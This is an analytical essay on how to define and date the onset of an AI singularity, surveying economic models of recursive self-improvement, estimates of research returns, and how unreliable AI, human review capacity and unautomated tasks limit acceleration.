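Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that this term concerns a system's effects on humanity, for example through the economy or the power of states, whereas AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do. A flawed system can therefore qualify as transformative if its effects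 are large enough.

Karnofsky's more detailed descriptions require more capable AI. One is of AI that could do everything human scientists do to develop a new technology, without their help. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he later focused on PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which is a system or collection of systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be bad at other things, such as comforting a child or running a restaurant. But AI that did nine-tenths of a scientist's work and left the rest to people wouldn't qualify, however useful it was. PASTA is therefore closer to the kind of definition that requires AI to surpass humans, but only at research tasks.

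The definition of PASTA also does not specify how much faster progress would become. The speed-up might be small if the systems were no quicker or cheaper than the scientists they replaced, or enormous if millions of fast copies could work at once.

Definitions based on an AI's effects are hard to interpret and apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, says that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps partly because people often talk about a "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar. It is also unclear whether to date transformative AI from when the system first exists or from when the transition becomes visible. Years may separate the two, and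 during that time nobody can be sure that the system qualifies.

### How useful is useful enough?

If any tool that speeds up research counts, the singularity began centuries ago with printing, which let scholars build on one another's results. Computers later took over researchers' calculations, and compilers spared programmers from writing machine instructions by hand. Some of these tools also help to make their successors, since engineers design new computer chips on computers.

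Yudkowsky put a version of this objection to Christiano, who had talked about AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a narrow algorithm helped to lay out a chip, and researchers with that chip could write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would count only if the whole field moved twice as fast, taking into account whatever still slowed it down. Yudkowsky then raised the possibility that people such as journal editors would come to limit the field's speed, so that the condition could never be met, however good the AI was. Christiano accepted this and said his prediction would then have been wrong.

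His answer turns "useful" into a threshold, and without one the usefulness argument can't give a date. A fixed speed-up like his is the simplest kind of threshold, if people can measure it. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. Christiano suggested tracking either algorithmic efficiency or how quickly results improve at constant spending. Both can be measured, but they may give different answers, and neither is a reason to set the threshold at two rather than three or ten.

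A fixed speed-up can also happen once and then stop. A compiler that rewrites programs to run faster can be run on its own code to produce a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on the same code produces the same program again, only sooner. If AI doubled the speed of all research and then improved no further, twenty years of progress would take ten. That would be a huge change, but forecasters could allow for it by halving their old time estimates.

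One way to exclude printing and computers is to require a visible change in the growth of the whole economy. In Hanson's estimates, farming and industry each began an era of faster growth, but printing and computers didn't. Christiano likewise defines a slow takeoff by world output, which must double over four years before it first doubles in one.

Another possible threshold is the point at which AI does most of the work. In the example where people do one unit of research and AI catches up, AI does half of the total in the year when research reaches twice what people did alone, so this threshold gives the same date as a twofold speed-up. In practice, AI's share depends on what counts as work. Computers already do nearly all the arithmetic in science, which people once did by hand, but those people moved on to other tasks. Measuring the share meaningfully requires fixing the list of tasks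 in advance and deciding how much each is worth.

The researcher Tom Davidson did this with jobs, weighted by their economic value. As Alexander reports in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs to AI that can do all of them, and at most another year to reach significantly superhuman AI. If he is right, moving the threshold from 20 per cent of jobs to all of them changes the starting date by only about three years. The choice of threshold matters far more if the transition takes decades.

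The remaining candidate is a self-sustaining loop, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. This definition answers the objection about tools better than the other candidates do. A printing press can help an engineer learn to build a better press, but if the engineers stop work, the presses stop improving. The definition would also exclude what Altman has called a "larval" version of self-improvement, unless the help from AI had become strong enough to keep the acceleration going.

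The condition has to hold human effort fixed because people and their tools together already sustain civilisation's growth. Yudkowsky described the world economy's steady growth as what one would expect from a k very slightly above 1. Useful AI might raise that growth rate for years before AI's own contribution could sustain the acceleration.

A self-sustaining loop is the least arbitrary threshold, because the system's behaviour changes there regardless of which numerical cutoff people prefer. It is also the hardest to observe. Companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips, so progress just below the threshold would look much like progress just above it. Passing it wouldn't guarantee a mathematical singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to complete the loop rapidly approaches zero.

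## When help with research becomes self-sustaining

Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have complained that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Everyone means some kind of feedback in which AI's capabilities help make better AI. According to their note, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert applies it only when the feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for AI that develops its own successor without people.

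A laboratory can meet one of these conditions without the others. If AI writes most of its code but people choose the experiments and progress continues at the old rate, the laboratory has feedback but no acceleration. If AI later replaces the people and progress slows because the remaining problems are harder, the laboratory has full autonomy but still no acceleration. Another laboratory might accelerate year after year without full autonomy, with people still doing a tenth of the work.

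*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a longer list of rival terms, most of which never caught on beyond the publication that introduced them. The list includes two meanings from Clark, who calls AI that designs its own successor the "maximalist" version and a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories the "prosaic" one.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used for fundamentally different goals. An AI that corrects its own draft improves one answer, but that alone doesn't make the next AI better.

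The METR researchers decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and asked how strong the feedback is. With seven other economists, they wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), about what would produce a self-sustaining loop like the one described above. They call the result self-sustaining acceleration. Having AI do all the research is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

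### The strength of the loop

In economics, the elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output caused by a 1 per cent change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 1 per cent more staff raises a laboratory's output by 0.6 per cent, the elasticity of output with respect to staff is 0.6. If the elasticity stays at 0.6, doubling the staff raises output by about 52 per cent.

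Cunningham and colleagues start from algorithmic efficiency, A. One simple measure of it is how long it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. The loop then has three steps:

1. Better algorithms get more out of the same training compute, so the next model is more capable.
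2. A more capable model contributes more to research, so the algorithms improve faster.
3. The improvements add to A, which makes the following model more capable again.

A also affects its own progress without going through AI. Cunningham and colleagues call this effect the self-feedback loop. Known methods can help researchers find new ones, but the easiest discoveries have already been made.

Let s be the elasticity of the speed of algorithmic improvement with respect to A, leaving out any help from AI. Let m be the elasticity of AI capability with respect to A, and h the elasticity of the speed of improvement with respect to AI capability. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

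s + m × h > 1.

The two elasticities in the AI loop multiply because a change has to pass through both steps. If better algorithms hardly improve the models, or better models hardly help with research, the product is small even if the other step is strong.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of A is the yearly improvement divided by A. When A and the yearly improvement both rise by 1 per cent, the growth rate stays the same, so a total of 1 gives steady exponential growth. Below 1, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls. Above 1, each advance raises the growth rate, even with the same people and computers.

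As an invented example, if s is 0.3, m is 0.8 and h is 0.5, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and progress slows down unless somebody adds researchers or compute. If AI becomes twice as important to research, so that h is 1, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself. People could still be doing essential work in both cases.

Cunningham and colleagues report that s is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms also find s too low to sustain acceleration alone. Those industries kept growing steadily because they kept adding research effort. AI would have to make up for the shortfall, and their rough calibration suggests it doesn't yet.

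### From acceleration to infinity

If the total elasticity stays constant, it plays the part of the exponent in the growth equation that Sandberg reviewed:

dA/dt = gA^p.

Here p is the total elasticity and g sets the initial growth rate. If A starts at 1 and p is above 1, A reaches infinity after 1/(g(p − 1)) years. The table uses a g of 0.1, so A initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| p | A after 10 years | A after 20 years | Years until A is infinite |
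|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.0 | never |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.4 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 9.3 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | infinite | 20 |

The rows for 1 and 1.1 describe completely different futures but are hard to tell apart for a long time. After ten years, the growth rate is still 10 per cent in the first and has risen to 11.1 per cent in the second. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency are usually too imprecise to show that difference.

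Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. With a constant p, the condition for an explosion is the same as for self-sustaining acceleration, but the dates are far apart. When p is 1.1, a singularity defined as the start of self-sustaining acceleration would begin in year 0, while one defined as the point when capabilities reach infinity would begin in year 100.

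If p isn't constant, growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity, as in Kendiukhov's equation. Under dA/dt = gA ln A, the total elasticity is 1 + 1/ln A, which falls toward 1 but always stays above it. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whom Cunningham quotes, call this a "Type I" growth explosion and use "Type II" for cases where output becomes infinite at a finite date. The elasticity may also fall below 1, in which case the acceleration is only temporary.

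### The recursive reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences describes the same threshold in terms closer to the uranium pile. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), he asks whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger or a smaller one in the next development cycle. The answer depends on a recursive reproduction number,

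R = χa/σ.

Capability, x, measures on a logarithmic scale how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen. The other symbols are:

- a, the recursive gain, which is how strongly a small rise in capability would increase later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost.
- χ (chi), the operational closure, which is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches a successor system.
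- σ (sigma), the frontier hardness, which is how strongly the same rise in capability reduces research productivity because the remaining problems are harder.

Suppose a small advance could raise research productivity by 4 per cent, but half of that gain is lost because nobody has time to test the AI's suggestions. If the advance also makes further research 1.6 per cent less productive, R is 2/1.6, or 1.25. Small gains grow from one cycle to the next when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

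This is essentially Cunningham and colleagues' condition in different units. Because x is logarithmic, its rate of increase is a proportional growth rate. If improvements feed back into research without delay, that rate rises with x exactly when χa is greater than σ.

Burtsev works through an example in which x starts at 0 and can't exceed 1. He puts AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, and research gets harder as x approaches the limit, with σ = 2/(1 − x). Closure rises with capability as χ = 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), so half of the potential gain gets through at the start and nearly all of it by the time of AGI. Then

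R = aχ(1 − x)/2.

As AI improves, χ rises, which increases R, but 1 − x falls, which reduces it. R therefore peaks at an intermediate level of AI capability. Burtsev ran the model for several values of a, assuming that an improvement in AI takes half a year to help research. The table shows his arrival times alongside the values of R calculated from the formula.

| a | Highest R | Range of x where R exceeds 1 | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
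|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | none | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

The example shows what can happen when the threshold is a property of the feedback, but it is not a forecast. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and he says no direct measurements yet determine a, the shape of χ, or how research gets harder.

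### What crossing the threshold looks like

The crossing depends on the whole research system, including its people, computers and procedures, and needn't happen at any particular level of AI. When a is 3, R starts at 0.75. If the laboratory used three-quarters of its AI's potential contribution instead of half, R would rise to about 1.13 without any change in the model. At the level Burtsev calls AGI, R is about 0.74 when a is 3 and 3.7 when a is 15, so reaching AGI doesn't determine whether improvement is self-amplifying.

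People can also stay involved in the research. Burtsev points out that closure may be high in a laboratory where people check the AI's work efficiently, and low in a fully automated one whose results keep failing their tests. This fits badly with any definition that requires AI to work alone.

R may also pass 1 without anyone noticing. When a is 3, R exceeds 1 from roughly year 3 to year 8. If improvements returned to research immediately, the speed of progress would rise by only about 2 per cent in that period, and the half-year delay makes the rise even smaller. AGI arrives eleven years early because help from AI keeps research close to its original speed. Without that feedback, research at the AGI level would go at a quarter of its original speed because the problems are so much harder.

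A long delay between cycles makes the crossing even harder to notice. In Burtsev's model, a small gain can't grow at a rate higher than ln R divided by the delay, however much research is done. If R is 1.2 and the delay is half a year, the gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. Hiring more researchers won't shorten that time, but training and testing successors faster would.

Rapid progress doesn't prove that R is above 1. When a is 0.5, R stays far below 1, yet superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. More money and staff can also speed up research without changing R. Burtsev therefore thinks that rapidly rising benchmark scores are poor evidence that R is above 1. He would rather know whether successive advances in AI's research ability are getting better at producing further advances, which requires measurements over several cycles.

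Finally, self-amplification can end. R falls as x approaches its limit in every row of the table, and when a is 3, R drops below 1 well before AGI. Burtsev treats the limit as belonging to one way of building AI, so a scientific breakthrough might raise it. If the limit moved from 1 to 1.5 just as AI reached x = 0.5, R would rise from about 0.74 to 1.5 under the formula. Self-amplification could therefore begin several times.

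This is a problem for defining the start of the singularity as the moment when R passes 1. In the a = 3 case, the singularity would begin in year 3 and be over by year 8, about five years before AGI, and people living through it would notice little. That is far from von Neumann's worry that human affairs could not go on as before. When a is 15, AI passes both AGI and superintelligence in less than half a year, and R is above 1 throughout. R passing 1 marks a real change in the feedback, but how high R rises and how long it stays above 1 matter at least as much to whether the result counts as a singularity.

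It is also unclear whether R should be measured for each laboratory or for several together. Laboratories copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and use the same software. Suppose there are two similar laboratories, and an improvement in either leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large in the same laboratory and 0.4 times as large in the other. Each laboratory has an R of 0.7 on its own, but together they turn every unit of improvement into 1.1 units in the next cycle. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three research groups that each have an R below 1 on their own get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years because they share so much. Three laboratories that are more secretive, one of which starts with an R of exactly 1, take 6.1 years. Someone who examined the first three groups one at a time could therefore find no self-amplification in any of them.

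### Software alone

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) is the best-known attempt to estimate the strength of the loop. It starts later than the other models, with AI that can do every task in AI research. It then assumes that the amount of computer hardware stays fixed and examines whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress by improving software alone. "Software" here includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools built around a model.

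Eth and Davidson explain the possible outcomes with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers.

If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. Progress slows because the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the number keeps rising by half each time, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. If this continued forever, all the doublings would fit into 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed grows by less than a factor of two with each doubling.

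They measure this balance with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. An improvement in what AI can do counts as a doubling if it adds as much to research as running twice as many copies would. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, r settles at about 0.63, and if each takes one and a half times as many, r settles at about 1.7.

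Software can still improve a great deal in a year if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an r of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson guess that this improvement is roughly comparable to current yearly progress in leading AI, including the contribution of better and more numerous chips. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total.

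An endless series is impossible in practice, partly because developers have to train each new system. Eth and Davidson note that training runs would also have to keep getting shorter. If the first took two months and each later one took 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of them would fit into 20 months. But if every run took two months, no finite period could contain infinitely many, even with r far above 1. Ord's condition for reaching infinity also depends on this point.

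### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort grows. Across computer algorithms, for example, the median improvement in efficiency on large problems was about 28 per cent a year, while measures of the number of programmers and computer-science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, an estimate that Eth and Davidson say to treat with particular caution.

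They put more weight on work by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its median estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much an AI learns from a given amount of game data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Chess programs and logic solvers are only distantly related to modern language models.

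Even the image-recognition figure is an imperfect fit for the argument. It concerns the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the compute each copy uses after training. Epoch AI also counted researchers by identifying people who had published relevant papers, which is a poor measure of how good they were or how hard they worked.

Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r for what the data leave out. Techniques applied after the main training might double r, and so might improvements in what AI can do, rather than how efficiently it does it. These adjustments give a range of about 1 to 4. But the supply of compute was growing while researchers made all the past progress, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may be due to larger experiments. With hardware fixed, Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to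 2. They estimate a 30 to 60 per cent chance that software alone would produce an explosion after full automation, if society did nothing to prevent it.

The adjustments are mostly informed guesses, and any one of them is large enough to move r across the threshold. Halving an estimate of 1.4, for example, changes the prediction from an explosion to progress that fizzles out. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite later estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that are somewhat more favourable to an explosion, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress the substantial uncertainty, and judge that the help laboratories get from AI hasn't yet reached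 the threshold for an explosion.

### Before AI does all the research

The loop doesn't depend on full automation, though full automation makes the calculation easier. Cunningham and colleagues' condition can be rewritten in terms of r: acceleration is self-sustaining if r, multiplied by the elasticity of total research effort with respect to AI software, is above 1. When AI does all the research and doubling the quality of its software doubles total research effort, that elasticity is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1, as in Eth and Davidson's model.

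While people still do part of the work, the elasticity will usually be lower. If r is 1.4, a 1 per cent improvement in AI software has to raise total research effort by at least 0.71 per cent. If r is 2, the minimum is 0.5 per cent. If r is below 1, even full automation isn't enough unless better software raises research effort more than proportionately. So how much automation a laboratory needs to cross the threshold depends on how quickly its problems get harder, and two laboratories with the same AI might cross it at different times.

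*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and derives the conditions for an explosion in which the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. In its model, AI can improve in capability, by learning to do a larger share of research tasks, or in efficiency, by doing more work with the same compute on tasks it already performs.

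Each kind of improvement has its own rate of return, and both returns have to exceed 1 for research to become self-sustaining. If AI becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, progress is eventually limited by the people who do the rest. If it learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more work. In the long run, the slower kind of improvement determines the rate of progress, however fast the other is.

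Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45 and the return on efficiency at 1.07. The 95 per cent ranges are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When he sampled his uncertain inputs at random, 49 per cent of the samples produced an explosion. His model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training would stop the process.

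The 49 per cent is best read as a sign that current data can't settle the question. Most of the uncertainty that better measurements could remove is about how fast AI becomes more efficient, and published estimates of that speed differ by about a factor of ten. The share of draws that produced an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest, even though AI still couldn't do every research task in any draw in that fastest fifth.

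## How errors and missing skills weaken the loop

Errors and missing skills in AI can slow research in different ways. Because AI sometimes gets tasks wrong, somebody has to check all its results and redo some of the work. When it lacks a skill altogether, people have to do that part of the work at their own speed, which can limit the speed of the whole project.

### When unreliable AI saves time

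Suppose a person needs H hours for a task. An AI attempts it in a hours and succeeds with probability p. Somebody then spends c hours checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the attempt failed. The average time is

a + c + (1 − p)H,

which is less than H if

a + c < pH.

Using the AI saves time on average only if its time plus the checking time is less than the success rate times the human time. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and the AI attempts it in half an hour and gets it right half the time. A person then spends an average of four hours redoing failed attempts. If checking takes one hour, the average total is 0.5 + 1 + 4 = 5.5 hours, which saves 2.5 hours. If checking takes four hours, the average total is 8.5 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the AI. The break-even point is 3.5 hours of checking.

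Even very unreliable AI can be useful when checking its work is quick. If a computer can test the result, the AI can try again after each failure, and the average time becomes (a + c)/p. This is less than H under the same condition as before. An AI that succeeds once in twenty attempts, and takes 11 minutes to make and test each one, would finish the eight-hour task in about 3 hours 40 minutes on average. This assumes that earlier failures don't change the chance of success, but an AI that has misunderstood the problem may fail the same way every time.

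Checking the work in pieces also helps. Suppose the eight-hour task divides into eight equal parts, the AI has the same chance of success on each, and it gets all eight right half the time. It then gets each part right about 92 per cent of the time. If checking all the parts still takes an hour in total, a person redoes only 40 minutes of work on average, and the task takes about 2.2 hours instead of 5.5.

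The AI saves less time if the checker misses mistakes. In the example with one hour of checking, suppose that the checker misses one failure in ten, and that each missed failure later takes 40 hours to find and repair. The average rises from 5.5 hours to 7.1. If the repair takes 80 hours, the average is 9.1 hours, and using the AI wastes time. In AI research, such a mistake might be a faulty experiment that a laboratory relies on for months.

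If the AI's success rate rises to 100 per cent but people still spend an hour checking its work, the task takes 1.5 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast as doing it by hand. If they trust the AI enough to stop checking, the task takes half an hour, which is 16 times as fast. Much of the benefit of flawless AI would therefore depend on people knowing that they didn't need to check its work.

### Reliability and the length of tasks

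METR measures how reliability falls with length by estimating time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The choice of rate matters. Suppose that every hour of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, and that an AI completes half of all eight-hour tasks. It would then have these horizons:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
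|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 95% | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |

If the horizons at every reliability level doubled every six months, the AI would go from 50 to 80 per cent reliability on eight-hour tasks in about ten months, and from 50 to 99 per cent in about three years. Someone who dates the singularity from 99 per cent reliability would therefore place it about three years later than someone who dates it from 50 per cent.

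Real failures may not follow this pattern. An AI might always succeed at 70 per cent of tasks, however long they are, and always fail at the rest. Its 50 per cent horizon would be infinite, and it would have no 80 per cent horizon. More attempts wouldn't help with the tasks it can't do. A single horizon therefore can't show whether an AI makes random mistakes or lacks a skill.

Some evidence suggests that current failures are uneven in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite developers' own evaluations, in which recent models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but seldom solved complex debugging problems.

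### When checking falls behind

In the inequality, checking each task takes a fixed amount of effort, but a laboratory has a limited number of people who can check. If AI produces work faster than they can review it, the work either waits or goes ahead with less scrutiny.

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

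By the end, active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI may not have caused all of that rise. Comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusting for company-wide changes, gives a more cautious estimate of a 1.46-fold increase. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

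The company coped mostly by using AI to check AI's work. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers commented on about as many pull requests as before and approved most of the extra ones without comment, so the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

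This did not obviously harm the code. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss many defects and give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, or it may have missed mistakes that will cause problems later.

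Other developers are also using AI to review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13 and 23 per cent had let it generate review comments autonomously. Interviews suggested that people may be using AI for review because the number of pull requests is growing.

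Automated checking works well if the checker's mistakes differ from the author's. Suppose half of an AI's changes are faulty, and the reviewer accepts every good change and catches 90 per cent of the faulty ones. About 9 per cent of the accepted changes are then faulty. If the reviewer is a similar AI that shares the author's blind spots and catches only half the faulty changes, the figure rises to 33 per cent. In Burtsev's terms, such checking raises operational closure only if the results hold up later.

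### The limit set by the remaining work

The effect of a missing skill is easiest to see if everything else becomes instant. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI reduces 80 of them to nothing. People still need 20 hours for the rest, so the project goes five times as fast. In general, if a share f of the work becomes instant, the greatest possible speed-up is

1/(1 − f).

If f is 80 per cent, the limit is 5, and if f is 99 per cent, it is 100. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The limit doubles whenever the remaining share halves, so automating the last few tasks matters much more than automating the first few. Going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the limit, just as going from 0 to 50 per cent does.

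The automated work is rarely instant. If AI does 99 per cent of the work but works only ten times as fast as people, the project goes about nine times as fast, and the AI's speed limits the project much more than the missing skill does.

The limit also assumes that people can move to the work that remains. If programming becomes instant for a team of four programmers and one tester, all previously fully occupied, the team can finish five times as many projects if the programmers can learn to test, but no more than before if none of them can. The software company was between these cases because its pool of reviewers grew, but much more slowly than the number of pull requests.

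### Why complete automation might be different in kind

In an economy, where jobs are not usually a simple sequence of steps, more of one task can sometimes make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (q in the formula below). When it is 0, production needs tasks in fixed proportions. Below 1, every task is essential, so an infinite supply of one leaves total output finite. At 1 or above, an infinite supply of one task is enough to make output infinite.

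Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks used to account for a share v of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − v))^(q/(1 − q)).

When q is 0.5, this is the same as the simple speed limit. The table shows the results for other values.

| Share of costs automated | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
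|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 125 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 for the American economy and call the tasks that hold it back "weak links". They put software at about 2 per cent of the economy, so even infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. They estimate that thinking work people could do remotely on a computer makes up perhaps a third of the economy, and making that work infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

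In these figures, everybody else stays in their old job. If labour were the only cost and all the displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, the gain would be 1/(1 − v) times as large, or five times as large when AI takes over 80 per cent. The last row would still differ from the others.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply the idea to growth over time. As machines make some things cheap, spending shifts to what is still expensive, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Growth can therefore stay steady even when automation is nearly complete. But if AI fully automates production of both goods and ideas, growth can become explosive.

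Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines can never do 5 per cent of tasks. Output rises a long way as machines take over the other 95 per cent, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year. If machines instead take over every task by some date, they can produce more machines without human labour, and growth explodes.

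This is the best argument for dating the start of the singularity to complete automation. AI that does 95 per cent of the work may look similar to AI that does all of it, but the economy stabilizes only in the first case.

### Coding and releases

Researchers can test whether weak links hold back output in software, because developers record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared what each produced afterwards.

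With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 180 per cent more commits, or saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, close to Jones and Tonetti's figure for the whole economy.

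The gains shrank again after release. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to find them.

The number of releases is a poor measure of how much each one improves the software, and the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Even so, the study is strong evidence that a large rise in coding can produce a much smaller rise in finished work. An AI laboratory that measured its progress in lines of code could overestimate the strength of the loop many times over.

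The study is weaker evidence that people will always limit the later stages. Autocomplete, which helped only with writing code, raised releases by about 10 per cent. Agents that work alongside the developer also help at later stages and added about 20 per cent. Similarly, human review seemed essential at He and colleagues' company until the company began skipping it for a third of its changes.

### If automation keeps advancing

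The speed limit on research can keep rising before automation is complete, if AI keeps taking over tasks. If the human share of research halves every year, the limit doubles every year, even though people always have something left to do. The argument for complete automation leaves out this possibility because it covers only AI that does everything and AI that stops short of that.

Suppose people do all the research at first, their share halves in the first year, and each later halving takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the automated work is instant, research goes almost 100 times as fast after five years, when people still do about 1 per cent of it. The speed becomes infinite after ten years, when the human share reaches zero. Complete automation would then come at the end of the acceleration, so using it to date the start would give a date ten years too late.

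Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. They found examples both with and without explosive growth. Tadepalli considers the same case within AI research, where his conditions for an explosion require AI to improve in both capability and efficiency. So an explosion doesn't require complete automation, but steadily advancing automation may not be enough to cause one.

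There is some historical evidence that automating new tasks matters. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023, however much their existing machines improved. Productivity grew steadily over that period, so decades of advancing automation didn't cause explosive growth. The estimate is also shaky because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge when each task became automated. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, most of their estimated gap between the improvement of machines and of people disappears.

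Their simulations show that complete automation would be hard to recognise in advance as a turning point. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Three simulated futures, in which machines eventually do all tasks, nearly all, or all but 3 per cent, look the same for the first 75 years.

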